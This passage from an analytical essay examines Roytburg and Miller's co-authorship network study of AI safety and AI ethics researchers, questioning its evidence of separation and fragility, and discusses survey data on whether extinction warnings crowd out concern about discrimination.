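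Roytburg and Miller scored authors in the same way across all their papers. They excluded authors with only one paper, because a network full of people with one connection would be too sparse to analyse. Of the remaining 4,564 authors, 27 percent were pure safety, 22 percent were pure ethics and 51 percent were mixed.

The study's main result is that 83.1 percent of co-author ties stay within one camp. Safety researchers have 73.5 percent of their ties with other safety researchers, and ethics researchers have 68.2 percent with other ethics researchers. Both figures are lower than the overall one because a tie between the camps counts against each camp but only once in the total. These percentages are consistent with about 47 of every 100 ties joining two safety authors, 36 joining two ethics authors and 17 joining one of each.

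That calculation has no separate category for the mixed authors, who make up half of the network, so it must either have left them out or assigned each one to the nearer camp. If it left them out, the 83.1 percent figure excludes the people most likely to work across the divide and overstates the separation.

When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 authors with the most ties, the share of ties that stayed within one camp rose to 85.8 percent. It reached 90.7 percent when they removed 400, nearly a tenth of the network. The best-connected researchers therefore have a disproportionate share of the ties between the camps, so collaboration could suffer if a few of them retire or lose interest.

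Roytburg and Miller also measured how much the links between the two camps depend on these few people. For pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, they traced the shortest chain of co-authors joining them. The best-connected 5 percent of authors sat on 88.1 percent of these chains. (Their abstract attributes a similar figure to 5 percent of papers, but the results count authors.) When they kept the network as it was and assigned the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 percent. A few busy people hold most co-author networks together, and the divide between the camps adds less than two percentage points to their share of the chains.

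The removal tests don't support the claim of special fragility either. Roytburg and Miller write that the bridge decays much faster than in their random comparisons, but on their figures it held up slightly better. After they removed 200 authors, the top 5 percent carried 50.8 percent of the chains in the real network, compared with 47.5 percent with shuffled labels and 18.3 percent when they also rearranged the ties.

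The distance between the camps in the co-authorship network is a more reliable sign of separation, though a modest one. A chain of at most five co-authorship steps connects 16.9 percent of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with the 21.5 percent expected if the camp labels were random. At seven steps, the gap is smaller and no longer statistically significant. Two ethics researchers are less likely to be connected within five steps (15.0 percent) than an ethics researcher and a safety researcher, while two safety researchers are more likely to be (23.6 percent).

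### What co-authorship says about advocacy

Roytburg and Miller sorted researchers by topic, which doesn't reliably show what someone fears most. In their instructions to the language model, they gave a method to stop a chatbot producing harmful content as an example of safety research, but an engineer who works on such a method may have no opinion about extinction. They also used "jailbreaking" as a safety keyword and "hate speech" as an ethics keyword, so they would count someone who studies how users trick a chatbot into writing racist abuse as mixed, regardless of her politics.

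People also choose co-authors for reasons that have little to do with policy. They write with their supervisors, students and nearby colleagues, so two departments with no contact will produce separate clusters of papers even if everyone in them supports the same bill. Two researchers can also write a paper on testing methods together and then testify on opposite sides of a hearing.

The study's data leaves out most of the people who campaign for the four procedural demands, because lawyers at whistleblower groups, union officials and the staff of Demand Progress rarely publish at machine learning conferences. It also leaves out the California Report, which brought people from both camps together, and the Asterisk essay, because neither is a conference paper. Still, the study shows that the camps have few everyday working relationships. A safety researcher who needs help with a bill on hiring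 software, for example, is unlikely to have written a paper with someone who knows the subject.

Roytburg and Miller propose ways to create such relationships, including joint conference tracks that require technical and social scientists to write together. They also suggest shared tests, such as one that checks both whether a model resists jailbreaking and whether it treats groups fairly. An auditor using such a test would cover case A's problem and some of the safety camp's in a single report.

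### Do the two causes have to compete?

Survey experiments by Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence that warnings about catastrophe make people care less about discrimination, an effect that would give ethics advocates good reason to avoid the safety camp's campaigns. The applicants in case A are therefore unlikely to lose much public sympathy by signing a statement about superintelligence. But the experiments lasted minutes, while joining a coalition takes staff time away from an organisation's other work for years.

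The Future of Life Institute's own poll has the same limit, because it did not ask whether a legislature with time for only one issue should choose superintelligence or the protection of children and families. In February 2026 the institute surveyed 1,004 likely American voters. Of these, 69 percent agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is safe, and 73 percent wanted protection for children and families from AI designed to create emotional dependency. The institute wrote the questions, and some of them set an attractive list of protections against only a promise of speed, which probably raised the numbers. Still, voters in the survey saw no conflict between the two concerns.
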